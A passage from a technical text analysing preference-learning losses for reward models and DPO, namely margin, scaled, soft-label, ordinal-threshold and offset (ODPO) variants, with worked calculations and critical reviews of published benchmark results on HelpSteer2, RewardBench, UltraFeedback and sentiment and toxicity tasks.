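P("better") = σ(ζ₃ − g) − σ(ζ₂ − g), push = σ(ζ₂ − g) − σ(g − ζ₃).

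With cut points at 2 and 3, a pair labelled "better" gets a push of 0.83 at a gap of 0, 0.23 at a gap of 2 and −0.61 at a gap of 4. The push is zero halfway between the cut points.

That upper limit also makes the thresholds learnable. If a developer made m a learned parameter in the ordinary margin loss, it would decrease without limit, because a smaller margin always lowers the loss. Lowering ζ₃ makes "much better" labels more probable but "better" labels less probable, so its learned value balances the two effects.

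The word "margin" sometimes refers to a multiplier on the loss rather than a subtracted number. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the scaled loss alongside the HelpSteer2 comparisons, call the multiplier a margin term. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a Bradley–Terry baseline "with margin", and a reader needs the formula to tell whether the baseline subtracts the preference strength or multiplies the loss by it, and therefore which method its results support.

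### What the losses do with agreement and strength

The table gives the calculated best gap under each loss for the previous section's two examples. In one, 99% of people prefer the summary without the misspelled name, and every vote on either side says "slightly better". In the other, 75% prefer one response, and every vote says "much better". The margins and weights are 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95 respectively, and the cut points are fixed at 1, 2 and 3 on each side of zero.

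| Loss | 99% agree, "slightly better" | 75% agree, "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.60 | 1.10 |
| Margin | 5.59 | 3.70 |
| Scaled | 4.60 | 1.10 |
| Soft label | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Ordinal thresholds | 1.48 | 3.70 |

Only the ordinal thresholds give the larger reward gap to the "much better" pair. The scaled loss produces the same gaps as the plain loss, because multiplying every vote on a pair by the same weight doesn't change the balance between the two sides. Its rewards still measure agreement, and the label affects only how strongly the pair influences training. Soft labels make the two gaps almost equal, because the dissenting votes pull the gap for the "much better" pair well below its target.

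At a gap of 1.48, the ordinal model predicts that 24% of annotators will say "slightly better", but 99% did. Like the margin's noise model, it can't represent a small difference that everyone perceives the same way, unless the ranges become much wider.

The scaled loss does change the outcome when the two sides differ in how strongly they feel about the same pair. The best gap is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides' total weights. With weights of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", a minority that always votes "much better" outweighs a majority that always votes "slightly better" whenever the majority is below 75%. With Llama 2's larger margins, the limit was about 57%. In the divided population of the previous section, 60% of votes went to response A, although B did more good on average. If the people with strong feelings label their votes "much better" and the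 rest choose "slightly better", the scaled loss puts B ahead by about 0.3. This effect requires conflicting votes in the training data, and a dataset with one filtered label per pair provides them only indirectly, through similar pairs.

### Plain, margin and scaled losses on HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues compared three losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model. The margins and the weights were both 1, 2 and 3 for the three grades of preference. They trained each version twice, starting once from the chat model and once from a reward model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. These are the scores on RewardBench.

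| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Chat model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Chat model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Ratings model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
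| Ratings model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss scored highest from both starting points, beating the margin loss by 1.2 and 0.7 points. When training started from the chat model, the margin and plain losses tied overall, but the margin loss scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning.

To explain the result, Wang and colleagues compare loss values. When the gap is 1 and the label is "much better", the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They worry that such a high loss on a correctly ranked pair could move the model away from a correct prediction. But training updates depend on the slope of the loss. Here both losses widen the gap, and their slopes are almost equal in size, at 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss. The slopes differ more at larger gaps in either direction. At a gap of −3, the slope is 2.86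 for the scaled loss and 1.00 for the margin loss. At a gap of 3, the slopes are 0.14 and 0.50 respectively. The scaled loss therefore does more to correct strong preferences that the model ranks the wrong way round, and less to widen gaps that are already large.

Their argument about annotation errors is more convincing. Annotators are more likely to make mistakes when one response is only slightly better. At a gap of zero, the scaled loss pushes "much better" pairs three times as hard as "slightly better" ones, while the margin loss pushes them only 1.3 times as hard. The less reliable labels therefore have less influence under the scaled loss.

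The evaluation leaves some doubt about the size of the advantage. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so luck on the benchmark affects every figure. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so an overall score near 92 has a standard error of at least 0.4 points, although testing every model on the same tasks makes the differences between models more precise.

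Other choices mattered as much as the loss. The best scaled model dropped from 93.7 to 92.3 when the researchers used all the annotations instead of filtering out disagreement. The ratings model, trained with a squared-error loss on individual helpfulness ratings, scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons. Only the scaled loss improved on that starting point, so the comparisons seem to have added information that the plain and margin losses did not use.

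### Turning score differences into soft labels

A fixed list of soft labels suits a handful of grades. For numerical scores, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, compute the target from the score difference d:

target probability = σ(γd).

The loss is lowest when the gap equals γd, so the method pushes the gap towards a fixed multiple of the score difference. Despite its name, the method doesn't subtract anything from the gap. The coefficient γ converts points into log-odds and has the same role as the conversion rate η that links utilities to choices.

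Kim and colleagues tuned γ on validation accuracy. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores, they used 2.2 for DPO with a 2-billion-parameter model, 1.1 for DPO with larger models and 0.5 for reward models. With these values, the same one-point difference in scores implies that 90%, 75% or 62% of people, respectively, should prefer the winner. Since people's preferences don't depend on the model being trained, γ is better understood as a training setting than as an estimate of how people choose.

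They also used SHP, a collection of Reddit answers with net vote counts. In one pair, the answers had 142 and 140 votes. The model trained with plain DPO predicted a 96% preference for the higher-scoring answer, and the model trained on soft labels predicted 69%. A quarter of the training pairs differed by at least 27 votes. With γ at 0.3, the target for those pairs is above 99.9%, which makes the loss almost the same as in plain DPO, so soft labels changed training mainly for pairs with close vote counts.

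The main results compare chat models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, and both chat and reward models on RewardBench.

| Model and training data | Test | Plain loss | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, DPO on UltraFeedback | MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, DPO on UltraFeedback | MT-Bench | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO on UltraFeedback | MT-Bench | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO on SHP | MT-Bench | 5.13 | 5.57 |
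| Gemma 7B, DPO on SHP | MT-Bench | 6.49 | 7.23 |
| Gemma 7B, DPO on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 73.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 2B, reward model on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 63.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 7B, reward model on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 73.3 | 74.6 |

Soft labels helped most on the Reddit data, where plain DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model worse than it was before preference training (6.84). This fits the idea that a two-vote difference is weak evidence and that the plain loss gives it too much weight. The larger reward model improved from 64.7 to 70.0 on difficult chat comparisons but fell from 70.2 to 64.1 on reasoning.

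Kim and colleagues also trained two versions with uniform label smoothing, which lowers the target by the same amount for every pair. Both scored 7.12 on MT-Bench, below plain DPO at 7.40 and the graded soft labels at 7.53. This suggests that the graded labels helped at least partly because they reflect the strength of each preference, since uniform smoothing also discourages extreme gaps but did not improve the score.

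But these differences are small relative to the noise in the results. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs that had equal scores, plain DPO's score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Removing 65% of the pairs lowered it only to 7.07. Pairs with equal scores give no evidence about which response is better, so removing them should have had little effect. Training runs apparently vary by several tenths of a point for unrelated reasons, which makes the gain of 0.13 on UltraFeedback hard to trust. The gain of 0.74 on SHP is harder to dismiss. Kim and colleagues also picked the DPO checkpoints by their MT-Bench scores, and GPT-4 both scored the UltraFeedback responses and judged MT-Bench.

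Kim and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of n generated answers. With the plain reward models, quality peaked at n = 64 and, for the smaller model, had fallen slightly by n = 256. With soft labels, quality kept rising. Searching more candidates finds more answers with mistakenly high rewards, so this suggests that soft labels produced fewer large errors. They did not compare their method with a subtracted margin or a scaled loss.

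### Learning the cut points

Afsharrad and colleagues model strength labels with ordinal regression, the standard statistical method for ordered categories such as survey answers. Their main version is an ordered logit model, which assumes that the annotator perceives the reward gap with logistic noise and reports the range in which it falls. Training finds the rewards and the thresholds between ranges that make the recorded labels most probable. With only wins, ties and losses, and thresholds at m and −m, this is the Rao–Kupper model, and each additional grade adds a threshold.

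The middle range, from ζ₋₁ to ζ₁, represents ties, so the method can also use the HelpSteer2 pairs labelled zero, which margin training left out.

A model that learns the rewards and cut points together can lower its loss just by scaling both up. Suppose the range for "slightly better" runs from 1 to 2 and a pair with that label has a gap of 1.5. The model gives the label a probability of 0.24, for a loss of 1.41. Multiplying the rewards and cut points by ten changes the range to 10 to 20 and the gap to 15. The responses stay in the same order, but the probability rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair lies in its correct range, scaling everything up always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. The plain loss has the same problem on separable data.

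Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared cut points. This indirectly limits the rewards too, because the gaps have to stay near the cut points. Without the penalty, both the cut points and the rewards grew throughout training. The best value of λ was between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset.

The developer still has to choose λ, which affects the scale of the rewards, so Afsharrad and colleagues are only partly right to present the method as learning all its parameters from data instead of using hand-picked margins. With λ at 0.1, the cut points moved in sudden jumps between stable periods. The researchers found the rewards less reliable during these jumps and excluded checkpoints from them, which is unnecessary with a margin.

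HelpSteer's seven labels require six cut points. In the symmetric version, the negative cut points mirror the positive ones, so the model learns only three, while in the asymmetric version it learns all six. Afsharrad and colleagues motivate the asymmetric version with loss aversion and the possibility that people criticise more readily than they endorse. That effect is probably small in HelpSteer2, because its scale describes every preference as one response being better, never as one being worse. Position is a more plausible source of asymmetry, since annotators might be more willing to call the second response better, for a given difference in quality, because they read it last. In HelpSteer2, they slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of cases and the first in 14.8%, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses. A developer who randomises the order of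 responses has good reason to use the symmetric version.

A third version, the all-threshold loss, adds a separate logistic penalty at every cut point for a gap that falls on the wrong side of it. A gap several ranges away from the one its label calls for is therefore penalised more than a gap in a neighbouring range. However, the published formula puts ties and pairs whose first response is labelled "slightly better" in the same range, between ζ₋₁ and ζ₁. If the code has the same mistake, the reported scores are lower than the method can achieve.

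The spacing of the learned cut points would be direct evidence of whether annotators treat the steps between labels as equal. Afsharrad and colleagues plot the cut points during training but give no final values, reporting only that the inner ones settled sooner than the outer ones. Even exact values would describe only an average annotator, because the same cut points are used for all annotators and all kinds of prompt.

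### Benchmark results for ordinal thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using all three versions as well as margin, scaled and soft-label losses. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The table shows overall accuracy in per cent, and the last row is a calculated average.

| Benchmark, data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Symmetric | Asymmetric | All-threshold |
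|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
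| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
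| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| Average | 69.1 | 69.4 | 66.8 | 71.1 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

The symmetric version comes first in seven of the twelve rows, the scaled loss in two, and the margin, soft-label and all-threshold losses in one each. Afsharrad and colleagues say that their ordinal methods consistently match or exceed the older ones, and that the symmetric version beats all of them by 2% to 5% on average. Its average lead is 1.8 points over the scaled loss, 2.0 over the margin loss and 4.3 over soft labels, but the lead isn't consistent. With Mistral and HelpSteer3, for example, the margin loss scores 62.0 on RM-Bench and the symmetric version 60.1. The symmetric version is only 0.2 points ahead, on average, of whichever older method did best in each row. This comparison favours the older methods, because the best of three scores benefits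 from luck, but it is the relevant one for a developer who could try all three.

The other two ordinal versions did worse on average than the margin and scaled losses. The theory doesn't easily explain this, because the asymmetric version uses the same likelihood and could have learned symmetric cut points. Three extra numbers in a model with billions of parameters shouldn't cause enough overfitting to lower the score by 3.5 points. Unstable training is a more likely cause. With Zephyr and HelpSteer3, the asymmetric model scored 33.6% on RM-Bench's coding tasks, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while every other method scored at least 49.2%.

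Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed, so their tables don't show how much scores vary between runs, but two other comparisons give some idea. The Mistral and Zephyr starting points are both fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, yet training with soft labels on HelpSteer2 produced a RewardBench score of 69.4 with one and 80.7 with the other. The researchers also moved some of the training labels one level up or down at random. The symmetric version scored 84.3 with clean labels, 82.8 with a quarter of the labels moved, 82.9 with half, 80.8 with three-quarters and 84.6 with all of them. They consider these differences too small to be meaningful, but many of the differences between methods in the main table are no larger.

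The same experiment casts doubt on how well the benchmarks measure preference strength. Moving every label by one level turns "slightly better" into either "better" or a tie, but never reverses the winner. If accuracy holds up after this change, it can't depend much on the exact grade. The model could still learn that some differences are generally larger than others, because the noise averages out over many pairs. Replacing labels with completely random ones, which often reverses the winner, clearly lowered accuracy, to 75.7 with half the labels replaced.

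The averages still make the symmetric version a reasonable choice. Across the twelve rows, it beat the margin loss in nine, tied in one and lost in two, and it also beat the scaled loss in nine. However, these rows are weaker evidence than twelve separate comparisons would be, because both benchmarks tested the same six trained models for each method. The tables also leave out the plain loss, so they don't show how much any method gained by using strength labels.

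Results from Afsharrad and colleagues also qualify the HelpSteer2 result for the scaled loss. In their tests, the scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six comparisons on RewardBench, the benchmark Wang and colleagues used, but lost in four of six on RM-Bench. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data, although Wang and colleagues had found that more than one pass led to overfitting. They chose checkpoints by validation accuracy, which limits overfitting but doesn't ensure that it affected every loss equally.

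### Scoring each response as a distribution

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses "ordinal" differently, to describe scores from 1 to 9 for a single response rather than labels for a pair. The reward model assigns a probability to each score, using the language model's probabilities for the nine digits. The probability that the winner is better is the chance that a score drawn from its distribution exceeds one drawn from the loser's, and training maximises this probability. For example, it is 0.75 if the winner is equally likely to score 7 or 5 and the loser is equally likely to score 6 or 4. The final reward is the average score under the response's distribution.

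This stops training from pushing scores apart without limit, because the scores can't leave the scale. But if the model gives the winner a 6 and the loser a 5, both with certainty, the loss is already zero, so comparisons alone don't make the distance between two scores reflect preference strength.

The method adds that information by labelling each response "good", "normal" or "bad". Training then moves most of the probability into scores of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3, respectively. The labels describe absolute quality, so a pair of good responses and a pair of bad ones can have the same small difference in reward but very different scores. A Bradley–Terry model can't make this distinction because it learns only from differences.

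The experiments include a test on role-play responses labelled for quality. Its overall score is the average of pair accuracy and three measures of whether the highest- and lowest-scoring responses were good or bad.

| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry "with margin" | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Score distribution | 64.3 | 68.1 |
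| Score distribution with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The "with margin" baseline nearly matched the score distribution, and quality labels added another one to two points. On general benchmarks, the labels had mixed effects. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy on tasks with verifiable answers from 66.1 to 67.3 but lowered the RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. The paper attributes the mixed results to noise in the general-domain quality labels, which an AI model generated and people corrected only lightly.

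### Matching the loss to the labels

If several people have voted on each pair, a developer can use the share of votes as a soft label. The target gap is then the one the plain loss would learn from the individual votes, and nobody has to decide what "much better" means in log-odds. Soft labels are harder to defend when each grade is assigned a fixed value, such as 0.95, 0.85 or 0.75. A developer can check these values by collecting extra votes on a sample of pairs and counting how often people agree at each grade. The sample should include pairs on which annotators disagreed, since leaving them out would inflate the shares.

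Whichever loss the developer chooses, scores from a model judge must be scaled before the loss can use them. Soft labels have the advantage that a single number, γ, sets this scale. The developer can fit γ to human choices by finding the value that best predicts them from the judge's score differences. Tuning γ for benchmark accuracy instead can produce a value unrelated to how people choose.

The scaled loss is the simplest choice when each pair has one graded label and the reward model only has to rank responses. It doesn't require setting a value in units of reward, and it did better than the margin in the best-controlled comparison, though on only one benchmark. The developer still has to choose how much more a strong preference counts than a slight one. Like the plain loss, it also tends to let reward gaps grow on pairs where all the labels agree.

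Learned thresholds are more attractive when the size of the reward gap matters later, as it does in reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They use ties and set an upper limit on the gap for weaker labels. If the developer fits separate cut points for each annotation company, they also adjust for one company using "much better" more freely than another. But they need enough examples of every grade to locate the cut points, and a penalty that the developer has to tune. With only a few thousand pairs and little time for tuning, a small fixed margin avoids these difficulties and is the easiest of the four methods to remove as more data arrive.

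## Adding an offset to direct preference optimisation

Amini and colleagues subtract an offset from the reward gap in the DPO loss and call the resulting method DPO with an offset, or ODPO. If g is the gap between the two implicit rewards,

g = β log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)),

loss = −log σ(g − offset),

offset = α f(score(w) − score(l)).

The function f is increasing, so a larger difference in scores gives a larger offset. The coefficient α scales the offset, and setting it to 0 gives plain DPO. The scores can come from a classifier or from people's ratings. Developers can also ask annotators how much better the winner is, as Meta did for Llama 2. Training takes no longer than with plain DPO.

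Amini and colleagues justify the ODPO loss with the same noisy-threshold argument that justifies the margin. They describe ODPO as requiring the winner's implicit reward to exceed the loser's by the offset, which suggests a positive offset. But the formula they used in their experiments often gives a negative offset, which makes ODPO less demanding than plain DPO.

### From an offset to a change in probability

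An offset of 1, like a margin of 1, corresponds to a 73% preference, whatever the value of β. But how much the language model must change to produce this reward gap depends on β. Dividing the reward gap by β gives the log-ratio gap, which is the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. An offset therefore sets a target log-ratio gap of offset/β.

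| Offset | β | Log-ratio gap | Rise in the winner's relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 7.4-fold |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | About 22,000-fold |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | About 485 million-fold |

Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, used offsets to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model which instruction to follow when two conflict. For example, a platform's safety policy outranks a user's message. The offset grows with the distance between the two instructions' levels in the hierarchy. They point out that α is meaningful only relative to β, so they tuned the ratio α/β instead of α alone.

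They also say that well-converged DPO models have log-ratio gaps of about 1 to 5, and they call targets above 10 "aspirational". An offset of 1 is therefore realistic at β = 0.5, where it requires a gap of 2, and borderline at β = 0.1, where it requires a gap of 10. Their own final settings go much further. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the steeper of their two schedules gives the most serious conflict an offset of 4.8, which requires a gap of 48. If the model has reached a gap of 5 on such a pair, the push towards a wider gap is still 0.99, compared with 0.38 in plain DPO. An offset that the model never reaches keeps the push close to its maximum throughout training, so it works much like extra weight on the pair.

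The gap at the optimum can be smaller than the offset, although Bolliger and Jäger write that training drives it to at least the offset. With a 60% majority and an offset of 1 on every vote, for example, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.73, the same as with a margin of 1. The offset is only the gap at which a vote's push to widen the gap has fallen to half its maximum.

Whether α should change with β depends on why β is changing. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) writes β as the penalty for moving away from the reference model divided by the scale of the noise in people's choices. If the noise turns out to be twice as large as a developer assumed, the same difference in quality implies half as large a gap in log-odds. The developer should then halve both β and the offset, which leaves the log-ratio gap unchanged. If the developer instead halves β to let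 the model move further from the reference, the offset should not change, and the log-ratio gap doubles.

### An offset as a changed reference model

An offset is equivalent to a change in the reference model. Moving it inside the logarithm gives

g − offset = β [log(π(w | x) / π(l | x)) − log(exp(offset/β) × π₀(w | x) / π₀(l | x))].

The right-hand side is the ordinary DPO gap for an imaginary reference model, whose odds of producing the winner rather than the loser are the real reference model's odds multiplied by exp(offset/β). Suppose the real reference model is half as likely to produce the winner as the loser. With an offset of 1 and β at 0.5, ODPO trains as if the reference odds were 3.7 instead of 0.5. The model in training still starts at 0.5, so its odds begin below those of the imaginary reference. A negative offset lowers the imaginary reference's odds, so the model's odds begin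 above them.

A single changed reference model can represent all the offsets for a prompt only if they add up along chains of comparisons. They do when f leaves the score difference unchanged. The changed reference is then

π₀(y | x) exp(α score(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

which is also the best model under RLHF when the reward is α times the score. ODPO with this f therefore treats the result of RLHF on the scores as its starting reference, and the preference labels push the model beyond it.

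This could be a sensible way to combine scores with independent votes. If a vote for the lower-scoring response gets the same offset with the opposite sign, the best gap is the offset plus the log-odds of the votes. With an offset of 1 and a 75% majority for the higher-scoring response, the best gap is 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. But if the scores and votes reflect the same opinions, the method counts those opinions twice. Amini and colleagues always made the higher-scoring response the winner, so their experiments had no independent votes to combine with the scores.

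Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, use the changed-reference reading to explain the constant margin in SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of each response. They treat the margin as an imaginary reference model that favours every winner by the same factor. They give this factor as exp(γ) for a margin of γ, but their loss requires exp(γ/β). Mixing the imaginary reference with the real one raised the length-adjusted win rate of a length-normalised DPO model from 44.3% to 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the source of the comparison answers. *AlphaDPO* (2024) similarly describes SimPO, apart from its constant margin, as DPO with a uniform reference model.

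*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) points out that the reference model in plain DPO already acts as a margin that varies from pair to pair. If the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by 20, the margin at β = 0.1 is 2 in one direction or the other. On UltraFeedback, these margins were closer to zero on average, and less spread out, when the model being trained had written the responses. ODPO therefore adds its offset to a margin that depends on which response the reference model found more probable, which is unrelated to how much people prefer the winner.

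### What a logarithmic offset does

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues used the natural logarithm for f and set α to 1. With d for the difference in scores, the loss becomes

−log σ(g − log d) = log(1 + d exp(−g)),

and the push towards a wider gap is d / (d + exp(g)). Training starts from the reference model, where every implicit reward is zero. The starting push is therefore d / (1 + d) whatever the value of β, compared with 0.50 for every pair in plain DPO.

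| Score difference | Offset | Starting push | Push at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 1 (same as plain DPO) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

A score difference d below 1 gives a negative offset and a weaker push than plain DPO at every gap. Once the model clearly ranks a pair correctly, the push is roughly d times the plain one, so the loss behaves like the plain DPO loss scaled by d. When the model clearly ranks a pair wrongly, the push is close to 1 with or without the offset, unless d is very small.

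Amini and colleagues leave out pairs with equal scores because they have no winner. Plain DPO gives a pair full influence as soon as its scores differ at all, even if the difference is 0.001 and probably due to chance. A logarithmic offset instead shrinks a pair's influence smoothly to zero as its scores converge, which is a good argument for a rule of this kind.

The drawback is that the offset's sign depends on the units of the scores. A difference of 0.5 in probability gives an offset of −0.69 and a starting push of 0.33. With the same scores as percentages, the difference is 50, the offset is 3.91 and the starting push is 0.98. Multiplying all the scores by 100 adds 4.61 to every offset, although the responses haven't changed. Tuning α doesn't correct this, because α multiplies the offset, whereas the change of units adds to it. A developer could instead choose a score difference d₀ at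 which the loss should match plain DPO and set the offset to α log(d/d₀).

Logarithmic offsets are also not additive. Score differences of 0.2 and 0.3 have offsets of −1.61 and −1.20, which sum to −2.81, but the combined difference of 0.5 has an offset of −0.69. So with three or more responses to a prompt, no single change to the reference model would reproduce the offsets for all the pairs. The sentiment experiment below had only two responses to each prompt, so this problem didn't arise.

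### Negative offsets in the published tasks

The first experiment trained a model to write positive film reviews. A classifier estimated the probability that each review was positive or negative, and the reward was

- 1 − P(negative) if the classifier judged the review negative,
- 1 + P(positive) if it judged the review positive.

With only two classes, the more probable one has a probability of at least 0.5. Negative reviews therefore get rewards from 0 to 0.5, and positive ones from 1.5 to 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is at most −0.69 and their starting push at most 0.33. Two reviews with opposite sentiments differ by 1 to 2, which gives offsets from 0 to 0.69 and starting pushes from 0.50 to 0.67.

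The jump in the reward at a probability of 0.5 has odd effects.

| Probability that each review is positive | Score difference | Offset | Starting push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 and 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.73 | 0.32 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The classifier gives the two reviews in the third row nearly the same score, but the offset pushes them apart more strongly than the two in the second row, where one review is clearly positive and the other is about as likely to be positive as negative. The offset depends mostly on whether the two reviews fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold.

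In the second experiment, which aimed to make a model's text less toxic, the offset was again the logarithm of the difference in reward. Amini and colleagues do not state the range of these rewards, but they describe their offsets as based on rating scales and "classifier probabilities". If the toxicity rewards were plain probabilities, no two could differ by more than 1, so practically every offset would be negative. The example command for this task in the method's code repository, rycolab's *ODPO*, sets β to 0.05. At that value, a reward difference of 0.5 gives a target log-ratio gap of −13.9. The loser could become about a million times more probable relative to the winner before the push reached half its maximum.

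The third experiment used summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7. The paper gives the offset as the "log difference" between the two ratings, which could mean the logarithm of the difference or the difference between the logarithms.

| Ratings | Logarithm of the difference | Difference between the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 and 1 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
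| 7 and 1 | 1.79 | 1.95 |

The first reading is more likely, because Amini and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that they scaled the difference with a logarithm, and they treat the second formula as a separate alternative. The offset is never negative on either reading. On the first reading, pairs one point apart train exactly as in plain DPO, and at β = 0.5 the largest possible difference, 6 points, corresponds to a 36-fold rise in the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

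The usual description of ODPO therefore fits the summarisation task but not the sentiment and toxicity tasks. Lambert quotes the claim that ODPO requires the difference in likelihood to exceed an offset, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) groups it with SimPO as a method with a target margin. Bolliger and Jäger describe the offset as never negative, although they quote the logarithmic formula. For sentiment and toxicity, it is more accurate to say that ODPO reduces the influence of pairs with similar scores.

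### Sentiment and toxicity results

For the sentiment task, Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB. They then had the model complete each review opening twice and used the classifier to choose the preferred completion. They trained models with DPO and ODPO on 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, using 14 values of β from 0.1 to 5, and sampled from every trained model with two random seeds.

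They judged the results by the average probability that the new reviews were positive and by the divergence from the original model. A result is on the Pareto front if no other result is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For toxicity, they used the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo and 10,000 prompts chosen because they were likely to produce toxic text.

| Task | Preference pairs | Share of the Pareto front from ODPO |
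|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5,000 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 7,500 | 66% |
| Sentiment | 10,000 | 100% |
| Toxicity | 8,000 | 100% |
| Toxicity | 9,000 | 100% |
| Toxicity | 10,000 | 57% |

Comparing whole fronts is fairer than comparing the two methods at one value of β, because an offset changes how far the model moves at a given β. But the shares don't show how far ahead ODPO was, and they can depend on very few points. A share of 57%, for instance, could be four points out of seven.

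A second comparison on the sentiment task measures the difference at β = 0.5 and includes SLiC-HF, an earlier method that requires the same fixed margin for every preferred response.

| Pairs | Method | Probability of positive sentiment | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | SLiC-HF | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | DPO | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | ODPO | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 7,500 | SLiC-HF | 0.81 | 3.56 |
| 7,500 | DPO | 0.83 | 4.13 |
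| 7,500 | ODPO | 0.87 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | SLiC-HF | 0.85 | 209 |
| 10,000 | DPO | 0.86 | 32.3 |
| 10,000 | ODPO | 0.89 | 18.7 |

ODPO produced more positive reviews than DPO at all three sizes. The 90% intervals for the two methods overlap for divergence but not for positive sentiment. ODPO's lead in positive sentiment was 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03, which gives little support to the claim that it helps most when data are scarce.

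β alone does little to control the model's divergence. At the same β, doubling the number of pairs raised DPO's divergence about 80-fold. The classifier's labels never contradict each other on a pair, so the gap that minimises the loss is infinite with or without an offset. The offset changes only which pairs have the most influence before training stops.

The toxicity results are stronger evidence that ODPO has an advantage when there is little data. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO left toxicity close to its original level, while ODPO cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO. It is strange that about 11% more data would improve DPO so much. Differences between training runs could be part of the reason, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs with the same settings.

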